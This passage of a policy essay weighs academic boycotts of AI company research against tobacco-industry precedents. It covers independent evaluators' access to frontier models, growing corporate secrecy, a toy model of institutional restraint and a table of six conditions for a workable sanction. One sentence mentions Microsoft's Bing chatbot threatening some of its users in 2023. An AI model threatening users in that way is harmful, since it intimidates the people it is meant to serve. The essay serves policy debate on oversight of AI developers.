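Abdalla and Abdalla treat this as a limit on their own analogy, because academics who want to do critical work may have to accept a conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare it to a world in which only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate and had good legal reasons to keep the data private.

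The latest arrangements give evaluators much more access, but the companies set the terms. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

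A rule like the one in SRNT's Oceania chapter, which bars anyone who has worked or consulted for a company in the past five years, could exclude some of the outsiders who know most about frontier models. But critics reasonably worry that an evaluator who hopes to be given access again has a reason to go easy on the company, even if nobody mentions it.

The University of California's old rule against sponsors who can block publication is a better model here than exclusion. Both arrangements would probably comply with it, depending on how freely the companies redact. Legislators could also remove much of the dependence by requiring companies to let unaffiliated researchers examine their systems, as Abdalla and Abdalla suggest.

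### Driving research out of sight

Refusal might also push risky research where outsiders can't see it. Tobacco companies' own scientists published more while journals and societies were tightening their rules, and the companies chose which studies to release.

AI developers have already become more secretive without a boycott. Casper and colleagues recall that before 2020 developers generally published the code and methods behind their best systems, but have since become much more selective. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Competition and public relations are enough to explain this secrecy, so a boycott of frontier work would add less to it than one might fear.

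Refusing to publish AI companies' research could still do damage, because it would block the work that companies are willing to share. That includes safety research, which 80,000 Hours counts among the most useful things a frontier company can do, especially if it publishes the results. Refusing those papers would leave outsiders knowing less without stopping anyone from training a model.

For military AI, *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving universities and funders a veto over the transfer and use of research, while leaving scientists free to study and publish what they like. Defined triggers, such as credible military use, would set off the veto, and the people affected could appeal. Two of the four authors work at Meta and Amazon Web Services, so a conference that excluded company employees would have had to refuse the paper.

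They also worry that restraint by some institutions rewards the others. In their simple model, an institution chooses a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1, while its competitors' average is *s*. With their default numbers, its payoff is 0.8(1 − *r*)*s* + 0.3*r* − 0.6*r*². The three terms represent the military funding it can win, the prestige of behaving ethically and the cost of restraint. The payoff is highest at *r* = (0.3 − 0.8*s*)/1.2, so the more its competitors hold back, the less restraint is in its interest. If every institution reasons this way, restraint settles at 0.15.

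The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that a veto would hold. But it shows why a university that refuses a contract on principle may achieve little by itself if another university will accept it.

### Six conditions for a sanction

The table rates tobacco-funded health research and three kinds of AI work on six conditions that make a sanction more likely to work without doing too much harm. "High" means the condition favours a sanction. The ratings are judgements, and adding them up would be misleading, because falling badly short on one condition can be enough to make a sanction fail.

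| Condition | Tobacco-funded health research | AI weapons laboratories | Company-funded AI policy research | Frontier AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on the harm | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| The target is clear | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| The target needs the community | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Those who refuse can find other funding | Medium | High | High | Medium |
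| The sanction reaches across borders | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| The sanction has a stated way to end | Low | High | Medium | Low |

Almost nobody disputes that smoking kills or that cigarette companies distorted research on it. Many AI researchers oppose weapons that choose their own targets, but many also want to help defend their country. Most people would object to undisclosed company funding of policy research, although the evidence that it changes conclusions is still limited. Well-informed people disagree about whether frontier AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.

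Cigarette makers are easy to identify, though subsidiaries such as Vectura complicate some cases. A weapons laboratory is also easy to identify, but its navigation software may work as well in a rescue submarine as in an armed one. In policy research, a grant for a particular report is easy to trace, while old internships and past co-authorships are not. Abdalla and Abdalla had to hold a vote to decide which companies counted as Big Tech. The frontier AI companies are easy to name, but some of their safety work also makes their models more capable.

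Tobacco companies could study health in their own laboratories, but they wanted the respectability that outside scientists gave them. A weapons laboratory at a university needs visitors and partners, unlike one inside an arms company. A company that wants to persuade legislators needs academics most, because its own policy papers are less persuasive. Frontier AI companies badly need skilled staff but could operate without a conference's approval.

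Tobacco researchers can get funding from governments and charities instead of the industry, though the California grants would have been hard to replace. Somebody who won't work on military robots can usually find civilian money for similar research, even if refusing sets them back somewhat. AI policy research needs money for salaries more than for data centres, and 14 of the 33 AI ethics researchers whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla could establish had no direct company funding. People who leave frontier companies can go to nonprofits such as Bengio's LawZero, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million, but few nonprofits can offer as much computing power as those companies.

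The WHO treaty gives tobacco sanctions some international reach, but China's state tobacco company still funded more than a third of the tobacco-funded papers in Braun and colleagues' count. Weapons laboratories serve rival states, so refusing weapons work in one country may just help another. International journals and conferences could agree on a common rule for AI policy research, though national think tanks wouldn't have to follow it. Barnett and Scher's halt on frontier AI would need governments to monitor computing hardware worldwide, which no profession can do.

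Most tobacco rules include no condition for lifting them, and Malone's condition, that the companies stop selling cigarettes, would require them to give up their main business. KAIST's president, by contrast, knew what to promise and promised it within a day. A condition for AI policy research, such as full disclosure and no sponsor veto over publication, would be easy to write, but no one seems to have adopted one. Barnett and Scher would lift their halt on frontier AI only once the field had "justified confidence" that it could continue without catastrophic risk, which they think might take decades. No company could meet that condition by itself, so it gives companies little reason to change what they do now.
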